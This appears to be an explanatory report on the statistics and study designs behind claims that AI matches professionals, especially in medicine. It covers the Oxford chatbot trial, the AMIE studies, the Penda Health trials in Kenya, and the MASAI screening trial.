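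Halving the margin quadruples the number of cases a study needs, so researchers are strongly tempted to choose a wide one. Even a margin of one percentage point would allow 50% more failures if the baseline failure rate is 2%.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, enrolled about 9,700 patients in Kenya, enough to look for a drop in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. They set no non-inferiority margin and warn against treating the lack of a difference as evidence of equal safety. A company that can't afford a trial several times that size can still make a narrower claim, such as one about a more common outcome.

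### A 50% win rate

Suppose judges prefer the AI's work on half of 220 tasks, the number in the open set of OpenAI's GDPval test. The 95% interval is

50% ± 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 220), or about 6.6 percentage points either way

The true win rate could therefore be anywhere from about 43% to 57%. If the system really is equal to professionals, researchers would need about 785 tasks to show that it wins at least 45% of the time, with the same error rate and power as before. A score for one occupation is much less certain because it comes from only five tasks. The formula isn't reliable for so few tasks, but it gives a margin of roughly 44 points either way, so a ranking of occupations by these scores is mostly noise.

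Collecting more grades per task narrows the interval less than the formula suggests. Putting OpenAI's 1,980 comparisons per model into the formula shrinks the interval to 2.2 points, but those comparisons cover the same 220 tasks, nine times each. Repeated grading averages out the judges' inconsistency and the model's luck on a particular attempt, but it doesn't show how the model would do on other tasks. The correct interval is therefore between 2.2 and 6.6 points before allowing for shared judges. Shared judges widen it again, because a judge who dislikes the AI's layout will mark the AI down on every task they grade.

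### Average and dependable performance

All these calculations concern average performance. A professional also has to get routine work right nearly every time, and two systems with the same average can differ greatly in how reliably they do that.

Suppose two systems are each right 97% of the time on 100 kinds of task. System A always fails on the same three, while System B has a 3% chance of failing each time it attempts any task. If each system attempts every task ten times, A gets 97 tasks right on all ten attempts, and B gets about 74. A clinic that learns which three tasks A fails can give them to someone else, but it would have to check everything B does.

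In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) built a test around this problem. They gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and each model tried them repeatedly.

| What counts as success | Five best models |
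|---|---|
| Right on a single try | 96% to 98% |
| Right at least once in repeated tries at a family | 100% |
| Right on every try across a family | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.8% |

The best models could solve every family, but on average they solved about one in seven inconsistently. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the model that reached 92.4% was GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released only in November. The weakest of the 18 models had an 80-point gap between the families it sometimes got right and those it always got right.

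These figures overstate how often models fail on easy work in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries and the failure would look absurd. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the result should worry a buyer of software that reads scans more than a buyer of software that drafts letters. People make slips too, so to claim professional-level consistency, a company would have to measure how consistent the professionals are.

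Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, did this for triage, the decision about how urgently a patient needs care. They changed details of wording that shouldn't affect the advice, and collected 225,000 model responses and 7,000 physician annotations. Changes in the patient's gender or tone shifted the models' recommendations more than the physicians'. Even before these changes, the models were more likely than the physicians to recommend unnecessary care, and the changes increased that tendency.

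In law, the equivalent problem is getting every part of one job right. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) separates tests that give partial credit from tests that require an answer to meet every criterion. On Legal Research Bench, the share of answers that met every criterion rose from 48% in July 2026 to 55% in October. On LegalReasonBench, no model met every criterion on any matter. Such scores depend on the length of the checklist, since a lawyer who gets each of 20 independent points right 95% of the time will get all 20 right only 36% of the time. They're still closer to what a client needs than partial-credit scores are, provided that lawyers take the same test.

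### Count severe errors separately

Neither an accuracy score nor a win rate shows how bad the failures are. Severe errors are also rare, so a system's average score can improve even as the system becomes more dangerous.

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, graded errors by the harm they could cause. They edited real questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists into 100 cases, then listed the actions a doctor might plausibly take in each, for a total of 4,249. Three physicians rated every action on a scale from 1 (doing it could cause severe harm) to 9 (leaving it out could cause severe harm). An error counted as severe only if all three agreed, and otherwise got a lower grade.

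Depending on the model, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases contained a potentially severe error. Doing nothing would have been a potentially severe error in 37% of cases, so every model was safer than that. A claim of professional-level performance, however, needs a comparison with doctors. Specialized clinical tools that search medical sources did best.

More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to suggest a vital test. Omissions are particularly hard for a reviewer to catch, because an incomplete answer can look like a complete one. A company whose doctors check only what the system wrote could easily wrongly record 3,000 cases as clean.

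These rates measure potential harm, assuming that a doctor follows the advice and adds nothing. An AI grader scored the answers. It agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other, but it often marked an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Wu and colleagues also tested 1,000 variants of the cases, and every model did worse on them. The variants add evidence about consistency, but neither they nor repeated grades count as new cases.

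Wu and colleagues argue that reviewing a sample of a system's answers can't systematically detect rare, severe failures. Difficult cases chosen to provoke such failures are a better way to identify them. But these cases can't show how often the failures happen in ordinary use, so a company also needs a large random sample.

The last example, again with invented figures, shows why one total isn't enough.

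| Errors per 1,000 cases | System | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| All errors | 20 | 40 |
| Severe errors | 5 | 1 |

A study with 1,200 cases per arm would have a good chance of showing that the system makes fewer errors than the professionals. But it would find only about six severe errors by the system and one by the professionals, too few for the difference to be statistically significant. The company could then truthfully report significantly fewer errors overall and "no significant difference" in severe errors, even though the system makes five times as many severe errors.

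## Test the system with the people who will use it

The person who writes a test case chooses which facts the system gets, but a patient or client has to choose them alone, usually without knowing which ones matter. A tenant who asks a chatbot about an eviction notice may describe the landlord at length and leave out the date on the notice, which could decide the case. The tenant then has to understand the reply and choose which of its suggestions to follow. Mistakes in describing the problem or using the reply can leave people no better off, even if the system does extremely well on written cases.

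### What happened when the public used chatbots

Researchers at the University of Oxford measured the effect of these mistakes in a randomized trial of 1,298 people, selected to represent the UK's adult population. *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which *Nature Medicine* published in February 2026. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, including a young man with a severe headache after a night out and a new mother who is constantly exhausted and out of breath.

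Participants had to name conditions that could explain the symptoms and choose a next step, from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), according to heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*. A control group used whatever its members would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

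| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right next step |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | 34.5% at most | about 43% |
| Control group | 47% | about 43% |

People who used a chatbot did significantly worse than the control group at naming a condition, and no better at choosing what to do next. The choice of what to do matters more for safety, because a patient with a brain bleed who goes to the hospital doesn't need to know the name of the condition. On their own, the models chose correctly only 56.3% of the time, so users weren't responsible for all the bad advice.

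In the chat logs, heise reports, the models named at least one correct condition in 65% to 73% of cases. Taking the middle of that range, about 26 points of the fall from 94.9% came from cases where the model never named a correct condition. The other 35 points or so came from cases where the model named one but the participant didn't give it as an answer.

Some participants left out facts the model needed. One described severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour without saying where the pain was or how often it came, and the chatbot suggested indigestion. The correct answer was gallstones, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). Two other participants described the same case of bleeding around the brain. One reported suddenly getting the "worst headache ever", and GPT-4o told them to go to the emergency room. The other wrote of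 a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested it was a migraine and advised resting in a dark room. Andrew Bean, who led the study, said that very small words make very big differences, but the second message also left out that the headache was sudden, a warning sign that a doctor would ask about.

Even when the model had the facts, its replies often mixed good and bad suggestions, and users struggled to tell them apart. A family doctor on the Oxford team writes in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that participants didn't always notice or remember the relevant diagnosis when they gave their final answer.

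Developers often save money by having a second language model play the patient. *Bot-ched advice* (Blackburn, 2025) reports that the Oxford researchers tried this too, and that the chatbots did much better with simulated users than with real ones. Exam questions were also a poor substitute for real users. In 26 of 30 comparisons, the models scored higher on MedQA questions than people using them did on the scenarios, and some MedQA scores above 80% corresponded to user scores below 20%.

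### Whether the invented cases explain the result

The bioethicist Zeke Emanuel and his co-author Abe Baker-Butler call this "just a bad study" in a reply that appears in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026). They argue that the participants were passing on somebody else's case, and that some of them did it badly. A real patient with the worst headache of their life, they say, would mention it, and would say it again if the AI asked.

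This is a strong objection to treating 34.5% as an estimate for real patients. People in pain know details that no scenario contains, and they have much more reason to read the answer carefully. Ethan Goh, who leads a Stanford group that evaluates medical AI, made the same point more mildly in the New York Times article that The Star reprinted.

However, the control group worked from the same invented cases and did better, so the invented cases can't easily explain why participants did worse with chatbots than with search engines. The objection also mainly concerns facts that participants left out, but more of the accuracy was lost after the model had named a correct condition. A participant who reads "gallstones" and doesn't repeat it isn't misreporting anyone's symptoms. Besides, parents and carers often describe other people's symptoms, so a public chatbot has to work for them too.

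The best evidence on whether real patients also leave things out comes from a Google study, *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), in which 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app described their own symptoms to an AI. The researchers randomly assigned each user to one of five versions of the AI. One version let the user guide the conversation, much as an ordinary chatbot does, while the other four asked follow-up questions to draw out more information. Later, 1,228 participants reported the diagnosis they got from a health professional.

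The four versions that asked more were on average about 28% more accurate than the user-guided one, and each difference was statistically significant. This suggests that people with symptoms don't mention everything relevant unless they are asked. Emanuel and Baker-Butler are therefore right that an AI can get the facts from a patient, but only if it is set up to ask for them. Breda and colleagues say that all the major consumer chatbots still leave the user to guide the conversation.

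*SymptomAI* is weaker evidence that AI beats doctors. The system's lists of five possible diagnoses were more accurate than those of clinicians, with an odds ratio of 2.56, but the clinicians could only read the transcripts and couldn't ask their own questions. The accuracy figures also measure the AI's lists, not what participants concluded from them. So the larger of the two losses in the Oxford study could still occur with a system that interviews people well.

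Another Google experiment did ask users what they thought. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared a plain chatbot with two versions of an agent that helps people prepare for a doctor's appointment, in a trial offered to 5,960 US adults. People who used the agents were more likely to feel prepared and confident about what to ask than people who used the chatbot. But they answered the survey right after the chat, before their appointment, so it can't show whether the appointment went better.

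### What newer models change

The Oxford participants used models from 2024. In the same New York Times article, an OpenAI spokesperson said that ChatGPT's current models are significantly better at health questions and about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. The doctor writing for Gavi replies that triage studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain. Both could be right, because a model can improve a lot and still give advice too early.

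The evidence on triage is weaker than it sounds. One widely reported study found that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, recommended care that wasn't urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that this figure comes from four cases, each tested in 16 variants. They gave the basic version of each case to six newer models from several companies.

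| How the models received the case and answered | Emergencies rated as less urgent |
|---|---|
| Original exam-style prompt, answer by letter | 17% |
| Patient-style message, answer by letter | 21% |
| Patient-style message, answer in the model's own words | 50% |

The 50% is less alarming than it looks, because every one of those answers recommended care the same day, which the scoring placed one category below "emergency department now". In 60% of the free-text answers, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on something the patient was asked to check or report. A test with one message and one reply can't show what the patient would have said next. These results are therefore a good reason to test with users, but they don't show how users of the newer models would fare.

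Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) studied the start of the conversation in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*. In July 2026 they sent the opening messages of four scripted patients to three models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The messages were short, misspelled and vague. One patient was vomiting and thought it might be food poisoning. Later messages revealed that the patient had diabetes and had skipped insulin, which together with the other symptoms suggested a life-threatening complication.

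In 9 of the 12 combinations of model and case, the first reply included advice on home care before the patient had answered any questions. None of the models asked the vomiting patient about chronic illness or regular medicines in its first reply. After the researchers added a short instruction to ask about urgent matters first, none of the 12 first replies included home-care advice, but only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illness or medicines.

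Four scripts are too few to estimate how often this happens, and early advice isn't always harmful. The models also corrected nearly every dangerous plan that a patient stated outright, such as going to sleep instead of getting help. Still, one paragraph of instructions changed the models' behavior a lot, so a company should test the product exactly as its customers will get it. Repeating the Oxford trial with a current model would be the most direct answer to the argument about old models.

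### AMIE with patient actors

Emanuel and Baker-Butler also argue that better studies contradict the Oxford result. They begin with AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a Google system that interviews patients and suggests diagnoses. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) compared it with 20 primary care physicians on 159 scenarios from Canada, the UK and India. Trained actors played the patients and had one text conversation with AMIE and another with a physician, in random order and without being told which was which.

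AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the physicians', both for the first choice and for longer lists. Specialist physicians rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26. Emanuel and Baker-Butler cite the ratings for taking a history. For drawing out the patient's main complaint, the specialists judged AMIE favorably in 97% of cases and the physicians in 50%. For asking about medicines, the figures were 68% and 45%.

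But the actors didn't have the symptoms either, so if the Oxford study fails because its participants relayed invented cases, the same objection applies to this study. Trained actors are also probably more reliable than members of the public, because they have learned the case and are expected to present it consistently.

The higher ratings also did not mean that AMIE got more useful facts. Tu and colleagues had AMIE make diagnoses from transcripts of the physicians' conversations. It was about as accurate with these as with its own conversations, and more accurate than the physicians in both cases. They conclude that AMIE and the physicians were roughly equal at gathering information, and that AMIE was better at interpreting it. This result is impressive, but it contradicts the claim that AI is better than doctors at getting the facts from a patient.

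The physicians also had to consult by text chat, which they were not used to doing. Tu and colleagues say the study doesn't represent usual practice. In a separate test with simulated patients, AMIE handled many personalities but was less accurate when the patient had low English literacy. A clinic that serves many such patients would need to test AMIE's accuracy with its own patients.

### AMIE with real patients

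Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston then tested AMIE with real patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports on 100 adults who had booked an urgent care visit at the hospital's primary care clinic between April and November 2025. Each chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before the visit. AMIE asked about the problem and then presented possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor, who received the transcript and a summary before the visit.

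A supervising physician watched every chat live through a shared screen and had to stop it if there was an immediate risk of harm to anyone, the AI caused serious distress, its advice could do clinical harm, or the patient asked to stop. No chat had to be stopped, although 100 chats are too few to rule out serious problems. The supervisor did speak to patients on three occasions, once to rule out a possible emergency, once to clarify when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE after it mistook a past operation for an upcoming one.

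Eight weeks later, three internists used the medical records to settle on a final diagnosis for the 98 patients who had attended their visit. AMIE's list of up to seven possibilities included that diagnosis in 90% of cases. It was among the first three in 75% of cases and at the top in 56%, which is the figure that matters for someone who reads only the first suggestion.

The 90% figure may be slightly too high. In 52 of the 98 cases, no diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis, so the diagnosis often depended on the judgment of the doctor who saw the patient, and that doctor could have read AMIE's list beforehand. Accuracy was still high in the 46 cases confirmed by a test, though somewhat lower than in the others.

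Other physicians then compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with the doctors', without being told the source. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but the doctors' plans were significantly more practical and cost-effective. The doctors had an advantage because they had the patient's records and AMIE's transcript and could examine the patient. Because they had the transcript, the study didn't compare AMIE with doctors working without it.

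The blinding was only partly successful. Brodeur and colleagues report that the raters guessed the source in 84% of cases and were correct in 59% of all cases, so about 70% of their guesses were right.

The study's biggest limitation is that it had no control arm. Every patient used AMIE, so nobody can tell whether their visits went better than they would have with the clinic's ordinary intake. Google's own announcement, *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026), says the results therefore can't support quantitative claims about efficacy. Most of the doctors who had read the transcript found it helpful, but that is only their impression of the visit.

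The patients were also a selected group. Clinic staff had already sent emergencies elsewhere, so the study didn't test whether AMIE could recognize a real one. The study excluded pregnant women, people with mental health complaints and anyone without a laptop or desktop computer. Halfway through, the researchers switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because the system had become slow, so the results combine two models.

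Even so, the study showed that real patients rated the conversations less favorably than actors had in earlier AMIE studies, especially on trust. Fewer than half thought AMIE would keep their information confidential or that it seemed honest and trustworthy. Patients who doubt the system's confidentiality may well withhold facts it needs, and tests with actors can't reveal this problem because actors have no medical secrets at stake.

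### An AI's advice and the doctor's in 461 visits

The example that Emanuel and Baker-Butler called "even more impressive" also used real patients. *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) looked back at 461 visits to Cedars-Sinai Connect, a virtual urgent care clinic in Los Angeles. The patients were adults with common respiratory, urinary, vaginal, eye or dental symptoms. The AI asked each patient questions in a structured chat, drew on the medical record and gave the physician suggestions for diagnosis and treatment.

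Physicians later reviewed the visits and rated the AI's recommendations as optimal in 77.1% of cases and the treating physicians' in 67.1%, according to the medical reference service epocrates. If the AI and the treating physician got equal ratings in every visit where they agreed, the published percentages work out as follows.

| Result | Visits |
|---|---|
| AI and physician agreed | 262 |
| They disagreed, and the AI's recommendation was better | 96 |
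| They disagreed, and the physician's was better | 52 |
| They disagreed, and the two were equally good | 51 |

When the AI and the physician disagreed, reviewers preferred the AI almost twice as often as the physician. But the reviewers knew which recommendation came from the AI (HCPLive, 2025). The American Council on Science and Health's *Is the Chatbot Smarter Than Your Doctor?* notes that nearly 60% of the disagreements needed a third expert to decide, and that the study included only visits in which the AI was confident. The results therefore don't cover the patients the AI was unsure about. K Health, which runs the clinic with Cedars-Sinai, funded the study.

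Emanuel and Baker-Butler stress that the physicians did worse "even though" they had access to the AI's advice, but nobody knows whether the physicians read it. Caroline Goldzweig, one of the study's senior authors, calls this the study's "major uncertainty" in ConsultantLive's *Cedars-Sinai Study Finds AI Tool Could Improve Care*, because physicians had to scroll down to see the suggestions. If they read good advice and rejected it, that would be evidence that a doctor's involvement can make care worse. But if they never scrolled down, the clinic could start by moving the suggestions to the top of the screen.

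The study is good evidence that software can collect enough information from real patients to advise on common complaints. It is much weaker evidence about chatbots, because the Cedars-Sinai system, as Brodeur and colleagues describe it, combines older machine-learning models with fixed rules. Zeltzer and colleagues found that the AI was better at spotting warning signs and following guidelines, while physicians were better at adapting when new information came up during the visit.

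### What each design lets a company claim

A company can describe any of these results accurately and still be tempted to go one step further.

| Design | Claim it can support | Tempting claim it can't support |
|---|---|---|
| Written cases given to a model | The model names the condition when someone else has selected the facts | People who use the model will find out what's wrong with them |
| Public given invented cases, with a control group (Oxford) | On these ten cases, the chatbots didn't help people choose better than their usual sources did | Patients with real symptoms will be right 34.5% of the time |
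| Patient actors (Tu and colleagues) | AMIE diagnosed more accurately than primary care physicians in text chats with actors | AMIE is better than a doctor in a normal consultation |
| Real symptoms, with random assignment to different AI versions (Breda and colleagues) | An AI that asks more questions produces a more accurate list of diagnoses | Users understand the list and act on it correctly |
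| Real patients under live supervision, with no control arm (Brodeur and colleagues) | A clinic can use AMIE before visits, and its list usually includes the diagnosis | AMIE improves visits, or is safe without a supervisor |
| Past visits, with reviewers who knew the source (Zeltzer and colleagues) | Reviewers more often preferred the AI's advice on common complaints when it was confident | Doctors make the AI's advice worse when they read it |

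A company that wants to offer a chatbot directly to the public needs a trial that recruits people with a current problem of their own and randomly assigns them to the chatbot or to whatever they would otherwise use. The researchers would record what each person mentioned, what the chatbot advised and what the person decided to do. None of these studies used this design in full. A legal advice service could run the same trial with tenants who have just received an eviction notice, and check whether they mention the date.

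## Measure what happens to patients

Most of the studies so far assessed only diagnoses, plans or experts' ratings. Patients care more about getting better, which a better plan doesn't guarantee. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, offers a rare chance to compare the two kinds of evidence. Researchers tested its AI tool first by reviewing clinicians' notes and then by following patients.

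Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training followed by a supervised internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o each time the officer finishes a field such as the diagnosis or prescription. The tool then shows a green tick, a yellow bell that the officer can ignore, or a red pop-up that the officer has to acknowledge before continuing. The officer makes every decision, so neither study can support a claim about AI working alone.

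### Fewer errors in the notes

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits between January 30 and April 18, 2025. (The paper's two groups add up to only 39,579. It lists 20,589 visits in the AI group, while OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) lists 20,859, so the difference is probably two swapped digits.) Penda randomly gave half the officers in each clinic access to the tool. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which officers had it, then rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. The table gives the results from March 1 onward, after the officers had a month to get used to the tool.

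| Type of error | Reduction with AI | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 32% | 11 |
| Choosing tests | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

The last column can be used to estimate how common these errors were. Avoiding one treatment error in every 14 visits lowers the error rate by about 7 percentage points. If that is 13% of the original rate, physicians were finding treatment errors in about 57% of visits without AI.

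In the first month, treatment errors fell by 4%, which wasn't statistically significant. Penda then started coaching the officers and telling each one how they ranked against colleagues at resolving red alerts. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%. A clinic that buys the software without the coaching shouldn't expect the same improvement.

The bigger weakness is that the physicians saw only the notes. AI Consult prompts officers to write more, and by the end of the study officers using it typically wrote 600 characters per note, compared with 490 for officers without it. A fuller note can make a visit look more thorough even if the officer asked the same questions. The physicians also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error, with kappas of only 0.22 to 0.29.

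The reduction in treatment errors was 21.5% when GPT-4.1 rated the notes, compared with 12.7% when physicians did. Korom and colleagues suggest that this may be an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. The officers had been revising their notes to meet the criteria of one OpenAI model, and another OpenAI model then rated those notes.

Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visit. In the AI group 3.8% weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and about 60% of patients didn't respond. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis, which was another good reason for an independent trial.

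### The trial that followed the patients

Agweyu and colleagues ran that trial at 16 Penda clinics from April to July 2025, with funding from the Gates Foundation. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. The 9,691 patients were therefore randomized in groups, one per officer, rather than individually, a design called cluster randomization.

Treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which officers had the tool. Two family physicians, who also didn't know, judged each reported event.

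| | With AI | Without AI | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Hospitalization or death | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |
| Appropriate diagnosis in the notes | | | 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) |
| Appropriate treatment plan in the notes | | | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) |

The last two rows come from a review of 2,000 visits. As in the earlier study, the notes and plans improved, but patient outcomes did not change significantly.

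An odds ratio is easy to misread. epocrates' *AI decision support sharpens primary care notes, treatment plans* (2026) says officers with the tool were "about 70% more likely" to record an appropriate diagnosis. But odds are the chance of something happening divided by the chance of it not happening. If 70% of diagnoses were already appropriate, an odds ratio of 1.7 would raise that to about 80%, making an appropriate diagnosis only 14% more likely.

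Although the plans were better, the researchers also found no significant difference in the use of antibiotics for fever, malaria drugs or new treatment for high blood pressure. Officers could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so the written plans may have improved more than the care patients received.

Officers often didn't follow the advice. A panel of physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases and partly in another 57%, and the panel thought their response was unjustified in 72%. Unlike the 2025 rollout, the trial added no incentives to use the tool.

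The control group may also have learned from AI Consult. The trial started four days after the earlier study ended, in largely the same clinics, and randomly assigned the officers again, so some officers in the control group had probably used the tool that spring. Korom and colleagues found that officers with the tool gradually triggered fewer red alerts in the first place. If officers kept those habits after losing the tool, the gap between the groups would have been smaller.

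### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

Treatment failed slightly more often with AI (2.2%) than without it (2.0%), a raw odds ratio of about 1.08. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, which suggests that AI reduced failures by nearly a quarter. The two ratios most likely differ because the two groups of patients came from different clinics.

| Clinic | Patients with AI | Patients without AI |
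|---|---|---|
| Zimmerman | 1,088 | 401 |
| Umoja 1 | 310 | 723 |
| Pipeline | 90 | 585 |
| Kawangware | 329 | 24 |

Zimmerman supplied 23% of the AI group but only 9% of the control group. If its patients tend to do worse for reasons unrelated to AI, they raise the AI group's failure rate. This imbalance can reverse a result, as an example with two invented clinics shows.

| | With AI | Without AI |
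|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, where failures are common | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B, where failures are rare | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

The AI cuts failures by a quarter at each clinic, but the totals make it look harmful because most of its patients come from Clinic A, where failures are more common. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Adjusting for the clinic corrects this by comparing patients with others at the same clinic.

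Agweyu and colleagues don't report failure rates by clinic or discuss the reversal, so this explanation remains an inference. The adjustment also allowed for differences between officers, so one busy officer with an unusual number of failures had less influence on the adjusted result than on the raw totals. The model's estimates favored AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because this type of model pulls each clinic's estimate toward the overall average.

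The adjusted result is more reliable when clinics differ this much, and it came from the trial's main analysis. But adjustment can also make a disappointing result look better, so readers should check whether the researchers chose the method in advance. Agweyu and colleagues published their analysis plan, so readers can check this. Future trials could make such a large imbalance less likely by randomizing officers within each clinic, as Penda did in the earlier study.

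### What the trial leaves possible

If 2% of treatments fail without AI, the adjusted interval runs from about nine fewer failures per 1,000 patients to about two more. A separate model by Agweyu and colleagues gives a range of 13 fewer to one more, with an average of five fewer. The trial's designers had hoped to detect a halving of the failure rate. An effect that large now looks unlikely, but either a modest benefit or no benefit is still quite possible.

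A modest benefit could still be worthwhile. The model cost about four cents per patient, so preventing five failures per 1,000 patients would cost about $8 in model fees per failure. Spending on antibiotics also fell by about 15 cents per patient. Neither figure includes the cost of building the software or training officers to use it.

The 2025 study suggests why a benefit to patients might be small. Physicians found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without AI, but treatment failed for only 2% of the trial's control group. Even if errors caused every failure, only about one error in 28 led to a failure. So if AI prevents 13% of treatment errors, and those errors are no more dangerous than the rest, it can prevent at most 13% of failures. That is two or three per 1,000 patients, well within the trial's interval, so the two studies are consistent. The benefit could be larger if red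 alerts mainly catch the most dangerous errors.

Detecting such a small benefit would take a much larger trial. The last two figures below come from a standard calculation that assumes an 80% chance of detecting the effect and uses the trial's own allowance for clustering.

| True effect on treatment failure | Patients needed |
|---|---|
| Falls by half, from 2% to 1% | 9,000 (the trial's target) |
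| Falls by 23%, the trial's estimate | about 40,000 |
| Falls by 13%, in line with the drop in treatment errors | about 130,000 |

The trial's report also says that detecting modest differences in rare events would take more than 100,000 patients. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* identifies those events as hospitalizations and deaths. epocrates applies the figure more broadly, to modest outcome gains in general. After discussing the numbers, the researchers and their partners decided not to extend the trial.

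### A screening trial with a clearer result

MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial, shows that a trial can measure how AI affects patients when the task is narrow. Its software, Transpara, gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10 and highlighted suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the rest. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram.

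*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the effects on workload and detection. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues reported interval cancers, which appear after a clear screening. The table's counts of interval cancers come from the rates they published.

| | With AI support | Two radiologists |
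|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Scan readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers, with no significant increase in false alarms. The interval cancer rate passed the non-inferiority test described earlier. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

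Screening with AI found 76 more cancers but was followed by only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and finding them earlier may well help those women. Some might never have caused harm, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily. This is a known risk of screening, and 23 of the 76 were in situ cancers, which haven't spread into the surrounding tissue. About two-thirds of the rise from 73.8% to 80.5% comes from the extra cancers found at screening, so the rise can't show how many of those cancers would have caused harm.

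Interval cancers are a useful measure in MASAI because a missed cancer that later causes symptoms is close to what patients fear, and it depends directly on how well somebody read the scan. Treatment failure at Penda, by contrast, also depends on what made the patient ill and whether they took the medicine. Alastair Denniston, a researcher on the Kenyan trial, points out in the University of Birmingham's announcement that many patients in primary care get better whatever the clinician does. MASAI also randomized individual women, so its analysis did not need to adjust for clustering by clinician.

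The researchers released the results in stages. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, a safety analysis of the first 80,033 women found that detection hadn't declined. A hospital that wants to cut its radiologists' workload could follow the same order, first checking that screening with the system doesn't detect fewer cancers, then waiting long enough to count the cancers that screening missed.

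### Fewer deaths after a warning

Few trials of language models have measured patient outcomes, and the strongest result on deaths comes from a different kind of AI. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a review, describes a randomized trial of 15,965 patients in which software read hospital patients' electrocardiograms and warned the doctor if a patient seemed likely to die. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the AI group had died, compared with 4.3% in the control group, or about one fewer death for every 140 patients.

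A difference in deaths was easier to detect in this trial because more than 4% of the control group died, whereas the Kenyan trial recorded only six deaths in total. The software's warnings were also specifically about the risk of death. The benefit was mainly among patients whose electrocardiograms the software had classified as high risk. For them, the hazard ratio, which compares the two groups' death rates over time, was 0.69.

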